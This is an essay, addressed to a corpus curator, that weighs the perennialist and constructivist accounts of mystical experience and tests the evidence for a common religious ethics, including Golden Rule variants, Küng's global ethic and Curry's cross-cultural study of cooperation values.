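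The claims about experience and doctrine are easy to confuse because writers use the same terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* uses "essentialism" for the claim about experience and "perennialism" for the claim about doctrine. But in his *Introduction* to the archive of the journal *Religious Studies*, Paul Draper recalls that in the journal's early years "perennialism" often meant the view that mystical experiences are essentially the same everywhere. Green (1983), in *A Study of Mysticism and its Forms of Expression*, adds that the source of the experience should be considered separately. Two mystics might be in touch with the same reality and still experience it differently, as the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other.

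### The perennialist case

The idea goes back to Renaissance Florence. Marsilio Ficino (1433–1499), who translated Plato into Latin, believed that a single ancient theology had come down through the Egyptian sage Hermes Trismegistus and Pythagoras to Plato, and that it agreed with Christianity. His student Giovanni Pico della Mirandola looked for the same truth in the Kabbalah, the Qur'an and the Muslim philosopher Averroes. In 1540 Agostino Steuco, the Vatican's librarian, gave the idea its name with *De perenni philosophia*, in which he wrote that all peoples have always had the same knowledge of one principle of all things.

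Ficino thought Hermes was a contemporary of Moses, so the agreement between the writings under Hermes's name and those of Plato looked like independent confirmation. In 1614 Isaac Casaubon showed from the language of the Hermetic writings that they dated from the early Christian centuries. They agreed with Plato because their authors had learned from Platonists. Anyone assembling a corpus should worry about mistaking borrowing for independent agreement in the same way.

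The modern version owes much to India. Swami Vivekananda, who brought a universalist form of Hinduism to the United States in the 1890s, strongly influenced the English novelist Aldous Huxley. In *The Perennial Philosophy* (1946; first published in New York in 1945), Huxley describes a "Highest Common Factor" in all theologies. It has three parts: a divine Reality, which he also calls the Ground, underlies things, lives and minds; something in the soul is similar to that Reality or even identical with it; and the final purpose of a human being is to know the Ground. Huxley calls the last part an ethic, though it is a doctrine about what life is for rather than a code of conduct.

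He thought the Sanskrit formula *tat tvam asi*, "that art thou", expressed this most succinctly. He quotes the scene in the Chandogya Upanishad where a father has his son dissolve salt in water. The boy can no longer see the salt, but he tastes it at the top, middle and bottom. His father tells him that the true Self is present in the body in the same way.

Huxley's phrase "highest common factor" comes from arithmetic, where it means the largest number that divides every number in a set. The highest common factor of 12 and 18 is 6. Adding more numbers can never raise it, and adding 35 lowers it to 1. Similarly, Theravada Buddhists deny that there is a creator or a permanent self, so including them seems to leave little of the common core Huxley described. Huxley answered that the Buddha declined to speak about ultimate Reality and spoke only about the experience of reaching it.

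The most careful defense of the claim about experience is *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960), by the Princeton philosopher Walter Stace. Stace complains that earlier writers had asserted a universal core without checking. The American philosopher William James had listed four marks of mystical experience, the Canadian psychiatrist R. M. Bucke seven, and the Zen scholar D. T. Suzuki eight, but no mark was clearly on all three lists. Stace proposed to quote mystics from as many cultures as he could and work out inductively what their descriptions shared.

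Stace identified two types of mystical experience. In an extrovertive experience, a person still sees the trees and houses but perceives them all as one. In an introvertive experience, sensations, images and thoughts drop away, leaving only a unified consciousness with no particular content. Stace thought the introvertive type was the more complete. Both bring bliss and a sense of having met something sacred and objective. When a Christian reports union with God, Stace held that the Christian had the same empty unity as other mystics and afterwards interpreted it as union with God.

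The Traditionalists, a school that began with the French writer René Guénon and includes Frithjof Schuon and Ananda Coomaraswamy, think the common core is a doctrine. They distinguish the exoteric side of a religion (its laws, rites and public creeds) from the esoteric side, an inner teaching about the Absolute that few believers grasp. They hold that religions share this inner teaching even though their exoteric sides differ. Huston Smith made a related view familiar to Americans. His textbook *The World's Religions* has sold more than 2.5 million copies, according to John Horgan's *R.I.P. Huston Smith, Religious Scholar Who Defended Psychedelics' Spiritual Potential*.

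Traditionalists also reject any mixing of religions. They see each orthodox religion as a complete path that a person has to follow as it stands, so a curator who agreed with them would keep every tradition whole. Perennialism therefore doesn't automatically favor a blended corpus.

Taken together, the argument from experience to doctrine runs as follows:

1. Mystics in many traditions report a state in which thoughts and images fall away, along with the sense of being a separate person.
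2. Their reports differ because they interpret the experience afterwards, using the concepts of their traditions. The experience itself is the same.
3. When people who could not have copied one another report the same thing, they have probably met the same reality, unless there is reason to suspect a shared illusion.
4. So mystics of different traditions probably meet one reality.
5. What they teach about that reality, apart from its local expression, is also the same, and it is the truth that their religions express.

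Stace quotes the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who accepted a cautious form of this argument although he had no religious belief and had never had a mystical experience. Broad thought it more likely than not that mystics come into contact with some aspect of reality that other people miss, but he saw no reason to think it was a person. He also knew that agreement among mystics proves little by itself, since many travelers see the same mirage.

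Copying between traditions is hard to rule out. Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism, influenced Christian, Muslim and Jewish thinkers, so when a Rhineland friar, a Sufi and a Kabbalist all speak of the One, they are partly drawing on a common source. Modern writers are even less independent. Suzuki, who explained Zen to the West, had spent eleven years in Illinois working for a publisher who wanted to reconcile religion with science.

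### Katz and the empty experience

Steven Katz, an American philosopher and scholar of Judaism, argued against the idea that mystics have an experience first and interpret it afterwards. In the volume *Mysticism and Philosophical Analysis* (1978), he wrote that "There are NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences", meaning that memory, language and expectation affect every experience. The commentary *Katz (ed.), Mysticism and Philosophical Analysis* notes that he later called this his "working hypothesis". His claim is the best-known statement of constructivism, the view that a person's tradition shapes the experience itself and not only its description.

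Katz illustrates his point by comparing Jews and Buddhists. Jewish mystics have generally learned that God and creatures do not merge. They prepare by prayer and by keeping the commandments, and most of them report *devekut*, a clinging to God in which the two remain distinct. A Buddhist monk has learned that there is no permanent self, prepares by meditating on that teaching, and reports nirvana. It would be strange if years of training did not affect the experience they were meant to bring about. In *The mystical is culturally relative*, a later restatement, Katz stresses that mystics already belong to a religion, know its scriptures and nearly always have a teacher.

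The essay changed the field. By Katz's own account, most scholars until the 1980s assumed that mystical experience was the same across religions. In *Faith and Experience III*, a review of the 1978 volume, Simon Tugwell found that almost all its contributors attacked the ideas that there are one or a few essential experiences and that an experience can easily be separated from its interpretation. He doubted that either idea would survive.

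As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, Katz's argument is that mystics in different traditions have no experience in common, because their concepts completely determine their experiences and those concepts are pervasively different. But the evidence about training supports a weaker claim, that concepts influence the experience. If they only influence it, experiences in two traditions might still have a good deal in common.

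Several facts count against the claim that religious tradition completely determines mystical experience. Some people have mystical experiences that surprise them, without any training. Some mystics become heretics, which would be odd if orthodoxy determined what they experienced. A doctor with a headache presumably feels what her patients feel, even though she knows the medical term for it. Critics also point out that two people can see the same dog when one thinks "Jones's Fido" and the other thinks "a stray". The headache is arguably the better example, but even it shows only that shared experience is possible. The dog comparison assumes an object that a third person could go and look at, which mystics can't supply.

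Love of All Wisdom's *Mystical experience across cultures* (2022) makes the simpler objection that Katz assumes what he ought to prove. The phrase "working hypothesis" somewhat supports this, because a scholar who starts by assuming that every experience is mediated will read every report as describing a mediated experience.

Robert Forman, who edited *The Problem of Pure Consciousness* (1990), looked for a counterexample to Katz's claim in pure consciousness events, periods in which a person is awake but has no thoughts, perceptions, images or sense of self. If concepts shape an experience by shaping its content, they cannot shape an experience that has none, and Katz's claim is so sweeping that one clear case would refute it. Forman cites, among others, the German friar Meister Eckhart (c. 1260–1328), who wrote of a "forgetting" in which concepts and sensations vanish, and the sixth-century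 Buddhist Paramartha, who held that our concepts condition every cognition except that of emptiness.

It is hard to see how anyone could remember an event with nothing in it, or tell it apart from dreamless sleep. Defenders reply that people often recall things they did not attend to at the time, and that bare awareness might be one of them. The texts can also be read in other ways. Eckhart may have emptied his mind to make room for God, and a writer who describes the goal of a practice may not be claiming to have reached it.

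Yaroslav Komarovski raised a different problem in *Tibetan Buddhism and Mystical Experience* (2015). He argues that the realization of emptiness, which looks like a promising case for Forman, differs from a pure consciousness event in its nature, its causes and its effects on the person. In this realization, a Buddhist of the Madhyamaka school sees directly that nothing exists independently. It comes from specifically Buddhist techniques and serves Buddhist aims. In Tibetan practice, a pure consciousness event would be a minor episode at best.

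Komarovski's argument leaves open whether such events happen. But if he is right, finding them in every tradition would not establish the common core claim about experience. Insomnia also occurs in every tradition, but a common core has to matter to the traditions that share it.

### What the questionnaires measure

Mystics can only describe an experience once it is over, and everyone agrees that tradition colors the description, so arguments from texts tend to be inconclusive. In 1975 the psychologist Ralph Hood instead turned Stace's account into a questionnaire, the Mysticism Scale, with 32 statements covering eight features such as loss of self, timelessness and joy. He gave it to 300 students and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

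That first study produced two groups, one for the experience and one for its religious interpretation. A 1993 analysis of 740 people split the experience into introvertive and extrovertive parts, much as Stace would have predicted. In 2001 Hood and his colleagues reported that this three-part structure fitted both 1,379 Americans and 188 Iranians. A 2011 study with Chinese colleagues, based on interviews with 139 Buddhist monks and nuns, again found that Stace's features adequately described their experiences. Hood concludes that this kind of work gives "strong empirical support" to the common core claim about experience.

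The Iranian result gives some support to the idea of a common core, because it could have come out otherwise and strong constructivists would not have predicted it. But every statement on the scale comes from Stace's account, so respondents had no way to report a feature he left out. Similar patterns of answers also do not show that the experiences are the same. People in every country might say that spicy dishes make them sweat, even if they eat different dishes. Brain studies have not settled the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different kinds of meditation and mystical experience show different patterns of brain activity, which suggests but does not prove that the experiences differ.

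Research on psychedelic drugs has the same limitation. In a 2006 experiment at Johns Hopkins, Roland Griffiths and his colleagues found that 22 of 36 volunteers met their criteria for a "complete" mystical experience after taking psilocybin, compared with 4 of 36 after taking a stimulant. Love of All Wisdom traces the criteria to Stace's book and remarks that many scholars of religion already thought this conception of mysticism very dated twenty years ago. The experiment shows that a drug can produce what Stace described, but it doesn't show whether Teresa of Ávila had the same experience.

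Wayne Proudfoot's *Religious Experience* (1985) explains why it is risky to remove Teresa's own terms from her report. Proudfoot separates describing an experience from explaining it. If a hiker is terrified by a log he mistakes for a bear, the log can explain his fear, but a description has to call it fear of a bear, or it describes a different fear. Similarly, a historian may explain Teresa's raptures by convent life but has to describe them as she understood them. Stace changed what he set out to compare when he removed Christ from her report and called the remainder her experience.

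Proudfoot was also suspicious of the word "ineffable", which appears on many lists of common features. He thought mystics who use it are setting a rule that no description may apply, and two traditions can have the same rule about different things.

Both points have a fair reply. The hiker, once he has calmed down, will agree that he saw a large brown shape, so people can sometimes give a thinner description of their own experience and stand by it. Nobody can convey the taste of coffee to someone who has never had it, though no rule forbids trying, so calling an experience ineffable may sometimes be a plain report that it can't be conveyed. Evidence that mystics themselves accept his thinner descriptions would help Stace, but many theistic mystics would not accept them.

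### The same doctrine, or different destinations

In *Is There a Perennial Philosophy?*, Huston Smith (1987) answered Katz by separating doctrine from experience. Smith writes that Katz rules out a universal philosophy because experience is socially conditioned and societies differ. But the perennial philosophy Smith defends rests on metaphysical insight into how reality is ordered rather than on mystical states, so it could be true even if Katz is right about every experience. Smith also thought that perennialists conclude the philosophy is universal more by deduction than by counting cases, since someone convinced that a teaching is true will expect it to hold everywhere.

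This answers Katz, but it gives up the argument from agreement, which is a serious loss because that was the part an outsider could check. It also confuses being true everywhere with being taught everywhere. The germ theory of disease is true everywhere, yet most societies in history never taught it.

To find out whether religions share a core, one has to look at what they teach. The Dominican friar Gerald Vann did this in *The Perennial Philosophy*, his review of Huxley's book when it was new. Vann admired the book and thought it showed that mystics' claims are universal, but he found deep differences under "apparently identical sayings". He examined "that art thou" word by word. On "thou", he argued that in much Eastern teaching the self is meant to die, whereas Christ wants it to die and be reborn. On "art", he pointed out that a union needs two parties, so if the self is gone, the result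 is absorption and nobody is left to love God. On "that", he held that Christians mean a God who became incarnate once, in history, to change human nature, while other traditions have many incarnations with other purposes.

Vann also found that Huxley had changed the meaning of a source. St Paul writes that he no longer lives but Christ lives in him. Huxley suggests that the divine Logos lives Paul, as an actor lives his part. This reading gives Paul no more life of his own than an actor's part has, and Vann calls it "tendentious exegesis".

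The disagreements extend beyond Christianity. Mystics differ over whether the ultimate reality is personal, and over whether the self is an independent entity (as in the Indian Samkhya school), depends constantly on a god, or does not exist. James wrote of an "eternal unanimity" among mystics, then admitted a few pages later that it largely disappears when one looks at the whole range of them.

One can reconcile these views by ranking them, but the ranking usually favors one tradition. Followers of Advaita Vedanta, the Hindu school that teaches that only Brahman is real, treat experiences of a personal God as a stage at which illusion persists. R. C. Zaehner, an Oxford scholar and a Catholic, ranked experiences of a personal God above those of undifferentiated unity. He also had to claim that Buddhists had experienced something they explicitly deny, and he later conceded that Zen did not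 fit his scheme.

The theologian George Lindbeck thought the search for a common content was misconceived. In *The Nature of Doctrine* (1984), he argues that a religion is like a language, which children learn by practice and which makes new thoughts and feelings possible. He rejects the idea that people first have a religious feeling and then find words for it. In his view, therefore, Buddhist compassion, Christian love and the *fraternité* of the French Revolution are not versions of one emotion.

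But people do translate between languages, and some grow up speaking two. A convert from Judaism to Buddhism can often explain to old friends what has changed, which would be difficult if the two religions had nothing in common. Perennialists can also use the comparison. Rabbi Rami Shapiro says that religions are like languages, none of them true or false, and concludes that the ultimate truth is found in silence. The analogy alone doesn't show whether he or Lindbeck is right.

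In *God Is Not One* (2010), Stephen Prothero, a historian of religion, argues against the popular image of religions as many paths up one mountain, which Huston Smith also used. He says each religion starts from its own diagnosis of what is wrong with human life. For Christians the problem is sin and the goal is salvation; for Buddhists, suffering and nirvana; for Confucians, disorder and social harmony. So he sees little sense in ranking religions by how well they save people from sin, because they don't all share that goal.

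S. Mark Heim, a Baptist theologian, goes further in *Salvations* (1995). He suggests that the different goals may all be real and attainable, so that a Buddhist who seeks nirvana reaches it and a Christian who seeks communion with God reaches that. On this view, people who say that all religions lead to the same place fail to take seriously what the followers of those religions say they are seeking.

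The usual reply is to describe the goals more generally. The philosopher John Hick held that all the great religions turn people from self-centeredness toward what is ultimately real. This may well be true, but a description this general includes very little shared doctrine and is mostly a claim about character. Heim's position has its own difficulty, because he later explained the various goals as relations to different aspects of the Christian Trinity. That again puts one reality behind all of them, described in the terms of his own religion.

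Jorge Ferrer, a psychologist, proposed an attractive compromise in *Revisioning Transpersonal Theory* (2002). He agrees with constructivists that a tradition's practices help to create what its mystics experience, and with perennialists that mystics encounter something beyond their own concepts. In his view, people and an undetermined spiritual power together create different spiritual realities, so nirvana and union with God can both be genuine. He compares liberation from self-centeredness to an ocean with many shores. But if the spiritual power has no definite character, it is hard to say what would make any account of it mistaken.

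### Why an anthology of agreement proves so little

Huxley says he chose his passages mainly because they "effectively illustrated some particular point in the general system", and also for their beauty. Passages that conflicted with that system were therefore unlikely to be included, which helps explain why Sufis, Hindus and Catholics seem to agree so well in the book.

Suppose that eight traditions each have 10,000 passages about the highest good, and that in each tradition only 100 of them concern union with an absolute. An editor compiling a book of 400 passages could take 50 of those from each tradition. Every passage in the book would then concern union, although 99 percent of the passages available are about something else. The editor could compile the same book if 90 percent of them were about union, so readers can't tell from the book how common the theme is.

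The standard measure of how far evidence E supports a hypothesis H is the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

that is, how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here H is the common core claim about doctrine and E is the unanimity of the anthology. An editor who selects for agreement will produce a unanimous book in either case, as long as each tradition has a few dozen suitable passages. Both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is too, and the book should hardly change anyone's mind about H. It does show that each tradition contains some passages of this kind, which would surprise a person who thought that only Indians had ever written about union with the absolute.

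Selection can also occur in choosing whose testimony to include. Huxley used few professional philosophers because, he argues, only people who have made themselves "loving, pure in heart, and poor in spirit" can know the Reality directly. That is reasonable if the Reality exists, but a monk who met every condition and found no such Reality would presumably not count as having known it. Huxley also "almost always" took his Western material from sources other than the Bible, because he thought familiarity deadens readers to it. As a result, his book includes little of what the prophets said about wages and corrupt judges, and it often represents Christianity through Eckhart, some of whose propositions a pope condemned in 1329.

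When a passage he has chosen conflicts with his system, Huxley uses his commentary to reconcile them. Just after stating that one must know the Ground in the outside world as well as within, he quotes the English writer William Law as saying that God is present to a person only in the deepest part of the soul. He then says the contradiction "is not a real one".

Stace defines mysticism to exclude visions and voices, including the voices that Muhammad and Joan of Arc heard and the light that Paul saw on the road to Damascus. Muslims believe that the Qur'an came to Muhammad in words, so the event on which Islam rests falls outside Stace's core. He excludes these experiences because he thinks the most important mystical experiences contain no images, but a survey was supposed to help find out which experiences are most important. He also sets aside borderline cases that have only some of the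 common features, and says openly that recognizing them gives him an answer to any critic who cites one. With both rules in place, it is hard to imagine a mystic who could be a counterexample to his claim.

The same objection applies to those who select for difference. In 2013 Katz edited a large volume of mystical texts to show how sharply the traditions differ, so its variety should surprise readers no more than the agreement among the texts Huxley chose.

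A fairer test would set the sampling rule before anyone looked for agreement. Researchers could take every tenth page of the works that each tradition assigns to its own students, decide in advance what counts as disagreement, and have readers from several traditions judge the pages separately. The source would be hard to hide from these readers, because names like Krishna or Christ reveal it, and deleting the names would remove some of the disagreement.

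Training a model on passages selected for their agreement would make the circularity harder to see. If a user asked the model whether religions agree, it would probably answer yes, and the user might think it had reached that conclusion by reading everything.

### What a curator may conclude

Whether mystical experiences share a common core remains an open question. Katz has not shown that shared experiences are impossible, and Stace and Hood have not shown that they are common to all traditions. A curator can avoid taking sides by keeping mystics' own words. An editor who replaces "Christ" and "Brahman" with "the Absolute" builds Stace's theory into the corpus without saying so. Labeling first-person reports separately from treatises also helps, since a treatise may describe an experience its author never had.

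Religions do not share a common core of doctrine in their public teachings. The Traditionalists would agree, because they expect public teachings to differ, so no survey of those teachings could refute them. Their claim that religions share an inner teaching may be true, but a curator who uses it to select texts must first decide what that teaching is, and doing so means adopting perennialism. A sponsor is free to choose a perennialist corpus, provided it is labeled as one. Otherwise, perennialism belongs in the corpus as one tradition among others, with Steuco, Schuon and Huxley under their own heading.

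None of this refutes the common core claim about ethics. Katz's argument is about mystical experience, which most people who follow moral rules have never had. Prothero, who stresses how religions differ, grants that their moral rules overlap a good deal, though he denies that any religion exists mainly to teach ethics. Lindbeck's argument is a more serious challenge because it applies to moral words such as "love" and "compassion". If he is right, a Christian and a Buddhist could both endorse "be compassionate" and mean different things by it. The way to find out is to compare what each would have a person do in a particular case.

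## Whether traditions share a common ethics

The usual evidence that religions agree about conduct is the Golden Rule: treat others as you would want them to treat you. Wilson's anthology *World Scripture* has a page, *The Golden Rule*, that lists versions from different religions. The first is from Leviticus, "You shall love your neighbor as yourself", which is arguably a different rule. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* points out, loving people as oneself demands much more than treating them as one would like to be treated. A shopkeeper can treat customers as he would want other shopkeepers to treat him without loving them.

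### Four versions of the rule

The four texts below resemble one another more closely than many of the sayings on such lists.

| Text | Wording, in paraphrase | Who the "other" is | Place in the tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analects 15.24 (China) | What you would not want for yourself, do not do to others | Other people, seen through roles such as father and son | Confucius's answer to a student who wants one word to live by |
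| Talmud, Shabbat 31a (Judaism) | What is hateful to you, do not do to your fellow | "Your fellow", which many have read as a fellow Jew | Hillel's summary of the whole Torah for a would-be convert |
| Matthew 7:12 (Christianity) | Do to others whatever you want them to do to you | People in general | Jesus's summary of the law and the prophets |
| Mahabharata 13.114.8 (India) | Do not do to another what you would find disagreeable yourself | Living creatures | A summary of dharma, or right conduct, in a speech on non-injury |

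Three of the four versions of the Golden Rule are prohibitions, and people disagree about whether this matters. On one common view, the negative form only requires people to leave one another alone, while Jesus's version requires active kindness. Others reply that the positive form encourages people to impose their own tastes. Plaks (2015), in *Shining Ideal and Uncertain Reality*, shows that the traditions use both forms. The Didache, an early Christian manual, states the rule negatively, and the Confucian thinker Mencius urges people to work vigorously at reciprocity. The wording probably matters less than who counts as an "other".

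Matthew's version of the golden rule refers to "people" in general, and two chapters earlier Jesus tells his listeners to love their enemies. Hillel uses a narrower word, and Jewish commentators connect his saying with the command in Leviticus to love one's neighbor, which follows a ban on bearing grudges against "the children of your people". But the same chapter commands love for the resident foreigner, and Hillel was talking to a gentile.

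The scope of the Confucian rule is harder to establish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in traditional societies understood "others" to mean their relatives and their peers in class, gender or occupation. Wattles (1996), in *Confucian golden rule*, reads Confucius more broadly, because in one passage the rule follows advice to treat everyone one meets abroad as an important guest. The *Doctrine of the Mean*, a later Confucian classic, applies the rule role by role, so that a man should serve his father as he would require his own son to serve him. This takes their unequal positions as given, so it makes the hierarchy more considerate without abolishing it. The Roman philosopher Seneca applied the rule to slavery in much the same way, advising masters to treat their inferiors as they would want their betters to treat them.

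The Mahabharata's version of the golden rule has the widest scope. A few lines before it, the speaker condemns anyone who kills harmless creatures for his own pleasure. The elder Bhishma then argues against eating meat, although Chapple notes in *Ahimsa in the Mahabharata* that Bhishma allows some flexibility, perhaps for warriors. The same epic contains the Bhagavad Gita, which assumes that a warrior must wage war as a religious duty, as Sutton observes in *Perspectives on Non-Violence in the Moksa-Dharma-Parvan of the Mahabharata*. A warrior who followed both parts of the epic might give up meat and still go to war, while a Quaker who lives by Matthew 7:12 may well eat meat and refuse to fight.

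Traditions that teach the Golden Rule also disagree about how to treat enemies. Jesus told his followers to turn the other cheek, but Confucius, when asked about repaying injury with kindness, said that one should repay injury with justice and kindness with kindness.

### How much the resemblance proves

Plaks thinks the most significant similarity is that teachers in several traditions present the Golden Rule as the essence of everything else they teach. This is odd, because the rule leaves out creation, the unity of God, ritual and liberation from rebirth. He suspects that the teachers meant to provoke listeners who were too comfortable with their usual articles of faith. Hillel didn't think the rule was enough by itself. He told the convert to go and study the rest, which he called commentary. It includes the Sabbath and kosher laws, which nobody could work out by considering what he finds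 hateful.

*The Golden Rule* (Continuum, 2008), edited by Jacob Neusner and Bruce Chilton, provides a way to examine how partial the resemblance between traditions is. Its contributors ask four questions about each tradition: what the rule says, what it means, how it works and how it matters. A list of quotations answers only the first. Two traditions may word the rule almost identically, but one may derive duties from it while the other uses it mainly to introduce beginners to a much larger body of law. The chapter on early Greece, "Alternatives to the Golden Rule", is a reminder that people can also organize moral life around other ideas. The Jewish Book Council's reviewer nevertheless took the collection as support for a common core of ethical teaching (*The Golden Rule*, 2011).

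Wattles defends the idea of a single rule in his *Golden Rule introduction*. He argues that a difference in context does not prove a difference in meaning, because the rule's wording has some meaning of its own in every context. This seems right, and it is a useful check on scholars who treat any difference in background as decisive. But he concedes that only the Confucian, Jewish and Christian traditions made the rule a prominent subject of sustained reflection. He adds that Hindus and Buddhists may have the same virtues without giving the rule that prominence.

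Philosophers have standard counterexamples to the golden rule. A masochist who enjoys pain seems free to hurt people, and a judge who would want leniency for himself seems obliged to let every criminal off. Wattles replies that people can apply the rule to their own interpretation of it, by considering whether they would want others to use it that way. The philosopher Harry Gensler instead reworded the rule to say that a person must not do something to another while being unwilling to have it done to him in the same situation. The same situation includes having the other person's tastes, so the masochist must consider whether he would be willing to be hurt if he disliked pain.

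Gensler's version of the golden rule is more logical, but it only forbids inconsistency. Wattles quotes a passage from *Moby-Dick* in which Ishmael wonders whether to join his friend Queequeg in worshipping an idol. Ishmael would like Queequeg to join him in Presbyterian worship, so he concludes that he must join in Queequeg's. A missionary who believes that idolaters are damned could argue just as consistently that, in Queequeg's place, he would want somebody to stop him. The rule can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what is good for Queequeg.

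### Writing the shared rules down

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, ended *The Abolition of Man* (1943) with a collection of moral sayings from Egyptian, Babylonian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse, Hebrew, Greek, Roman and other sources. He used the Chinese word *Tao* for an objective moral law that he thought civilizations had generally recognized. He grouped the sayings under eight headings: general beneficence, special beneficence (toward family and country, for example), duties to parents and ancestors, duties to children and posterity, justice, good faith and truthfulness, mercy, and magnanimity.

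A curator who uses Lewis's appendix as evidence that traditions converge is using it for something Lewis said it could not do. He wrote that he had gathered the collection from whatever came readily to hand, and that placing John Locke beside the New Testament would be absurd if he were looking for independent witnesses. He also doubted that civilizations had arisen independently of one another. He was not arguing that the moral law is valid because everyone accepts it, since he thought even universal agreement would not convince people who could not see that the law was reasonable.

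Short quotations can also make rules look more alike than they are. Under general beneficence, Lewis quotes a Norse poem that places murderers in a kind of hell. Medieval Icelanders, however, distinguished murder, which the killer concealed, from a killing that he announced openly and could often settle by paying compensation. An English reader who sees only "murderers" will miss the distinction.

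The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng wanted religious leaders to endorse a text together. He drafted the *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic*, which well over a hundred of them signed at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago in 1993. It starts from the demand that people treat every human being humanely, supports this with the Golden Rule, and makes four commitments:

- to a culture of non-violence and respect for life;
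- to solidarity and a just economic order;
- to tolerance and a life of truthfulness;
- to equal rights and partnership between men and women.

The Parliament added a fifth commitment, to sustainability and care for the Earth, in 2018.

Hans Küng left the word "God" out of the Declaration Toward a Global Ethic so that Buddhists could sign it, and he avoided questions such as abortion and euthanasia, on which the religions disagree. Critics complained that the result was too general to guide anyone, and that its original four commitments follow the biblical commandments against killing, stealing, lying and adultery. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann objected that Küng was treating religions as a means to world peace, although believers do not see that as their religion's purpose.

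The declaration's fourth commitment is to equal rights and partnership between men and women. The declaration presents its ethic as something the religions already know but have yet to live by. Yet several of the signatories' religions exclude women from the clergy, and most of them have taught for centuries that wives should obey their husbands. On this point the declaration reads more like a proposal for reform than a report of what the traditions teach. The reform may be worth supporting, but a curator should label the declaration as a modern interfaith document, not as a summary of older texts.

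### Counting virtues and values

In 2005 the psychologists Katherine Dahlsgaard, Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published *Shared Virtue*, a survey of Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, Athenian philosophy, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. They wanted a classification of good character that did not simply reflect their own culture. For each tradition they looked for early and influential writings that discussed virtue explicitly, preferably in a list. They grouped virtues that seemed more alike than different and arrived at six: courage, justice, humanity (meaning kindness and love), temperance, wisdom and transcendence. Justice and humanity were the most consistently explicit. Courage was the least, and the Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist lists did not explicitly include it.

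The survey's preference for lists of virtues influenced these results. Confucius praises courage in the Analects, alongside wisdom and humanity, but courage is not among the five standard Confucian virtues. The survey also relied on Thomas Aquinas for Christianity and on the philosopher al-Farabi for Islam. Aquinas took his four cardinal virtues from a Greek tradition, and al-Farabi studied Plato and Aristotle closely. The Greek, Christian and Islamic traditions, three of the eight surveyed, therefore do not provide independent evidence on courage, justice, temperance and wisdom. An Islamic legal manual or a collection of monastic rules might have produced different groups of virtues.

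*Character strengths 75 nations update* reports a much larger study, in which 1,063,921 adults completed an online questionnaire built on the same research program between 2002 and 2012. People in different countries gave broadly similar answers, rating themselves highest on honesty, fairness, kindness, judgment and curiosity, and lowest on self-regulation, modesty, prudence and spirituality. The classification places self-regulation, modesty and prudence under temperance. The low ratings could mean that people no longer care much for a virtue the old writers prized, or that they value it but find it hard to practice. Self-ratings can't distinguish these possibilities.

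Anthropological records cover many societies that have no scriptures. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used these records to test a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

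The researchers took 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, chosen to limit the effect of neighboring societies copying one another. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on morality from 603 sources, and two of them coded every paragraph for approval or disapproval of the seven behaviors. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. Agreement before discussion was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.14 for dividing resources, because the third coder had included sharing in general. After resolving their differences, the coders had 962 observations, of which 961 showed approval. The exception was an ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because it showed they were not afraid.

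Evidence of approval was less complete than this total suggests. The team found it for respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping family in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, respect for superiors in 35, bravery in 32 and dividing resources in 9. On average, a society showed 4.4 of the seven. The gaps may reflect poor records, since better-documented societies tended to show more of the values. Curry and his colleagues found no society that condemned any of the seven, but they did not show that every society holds all of them. Curry went further in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

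The categories are also very broad. Seeking revenge and forgiving someone who apologizes both count as reciprocity, so a blood feud and a reconciliation can both be evidence for the same universal value. A mention of "property rights" was enough to count as approval of respecting property, and the researchers acknowledge that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own one another. Their definition of respecting property covers not stealing "from your group at least", which leaves open whether the rule protects outsiders. Versions of the Golden Rule differ on the same question. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people generally judged a wrong less severely when it had happened far away or long ago.

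In a comment published with the study by Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom praised the data but wondered what could refute the theory. He pointed out that people moralize much that has little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. These omissions matter for a corpus of religious texts because rules about food, sex, burial and ritual purity take up large parts of Leviticus, the Laws of Manu and Islamic legal manuals.

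Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to search the ethnographies for words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on the choice of 60 societies or on the judgment of three coders. But the study used the same archive and the same seven values, so it could not detect a moral concern that the theory had left out.

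### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

If the surveys are right, people of most traditions approve of helping their families and telling the truth, but they may do so for different reasons. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, told of a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why." Maritain thought this agreement was enough for practical purposes, even if a Thomist and a Marxist would never agree on the reasons for it.

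Agreeing on norms while setting aside the reasons for them worked fairly well for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia, which abstained, objected to the article on religious freedom because it included a right to change one's religion. Delegates could set aside their reasons when discussing religious freedom in general, but not when deciding whether it protected a Muslim who became a Christian.

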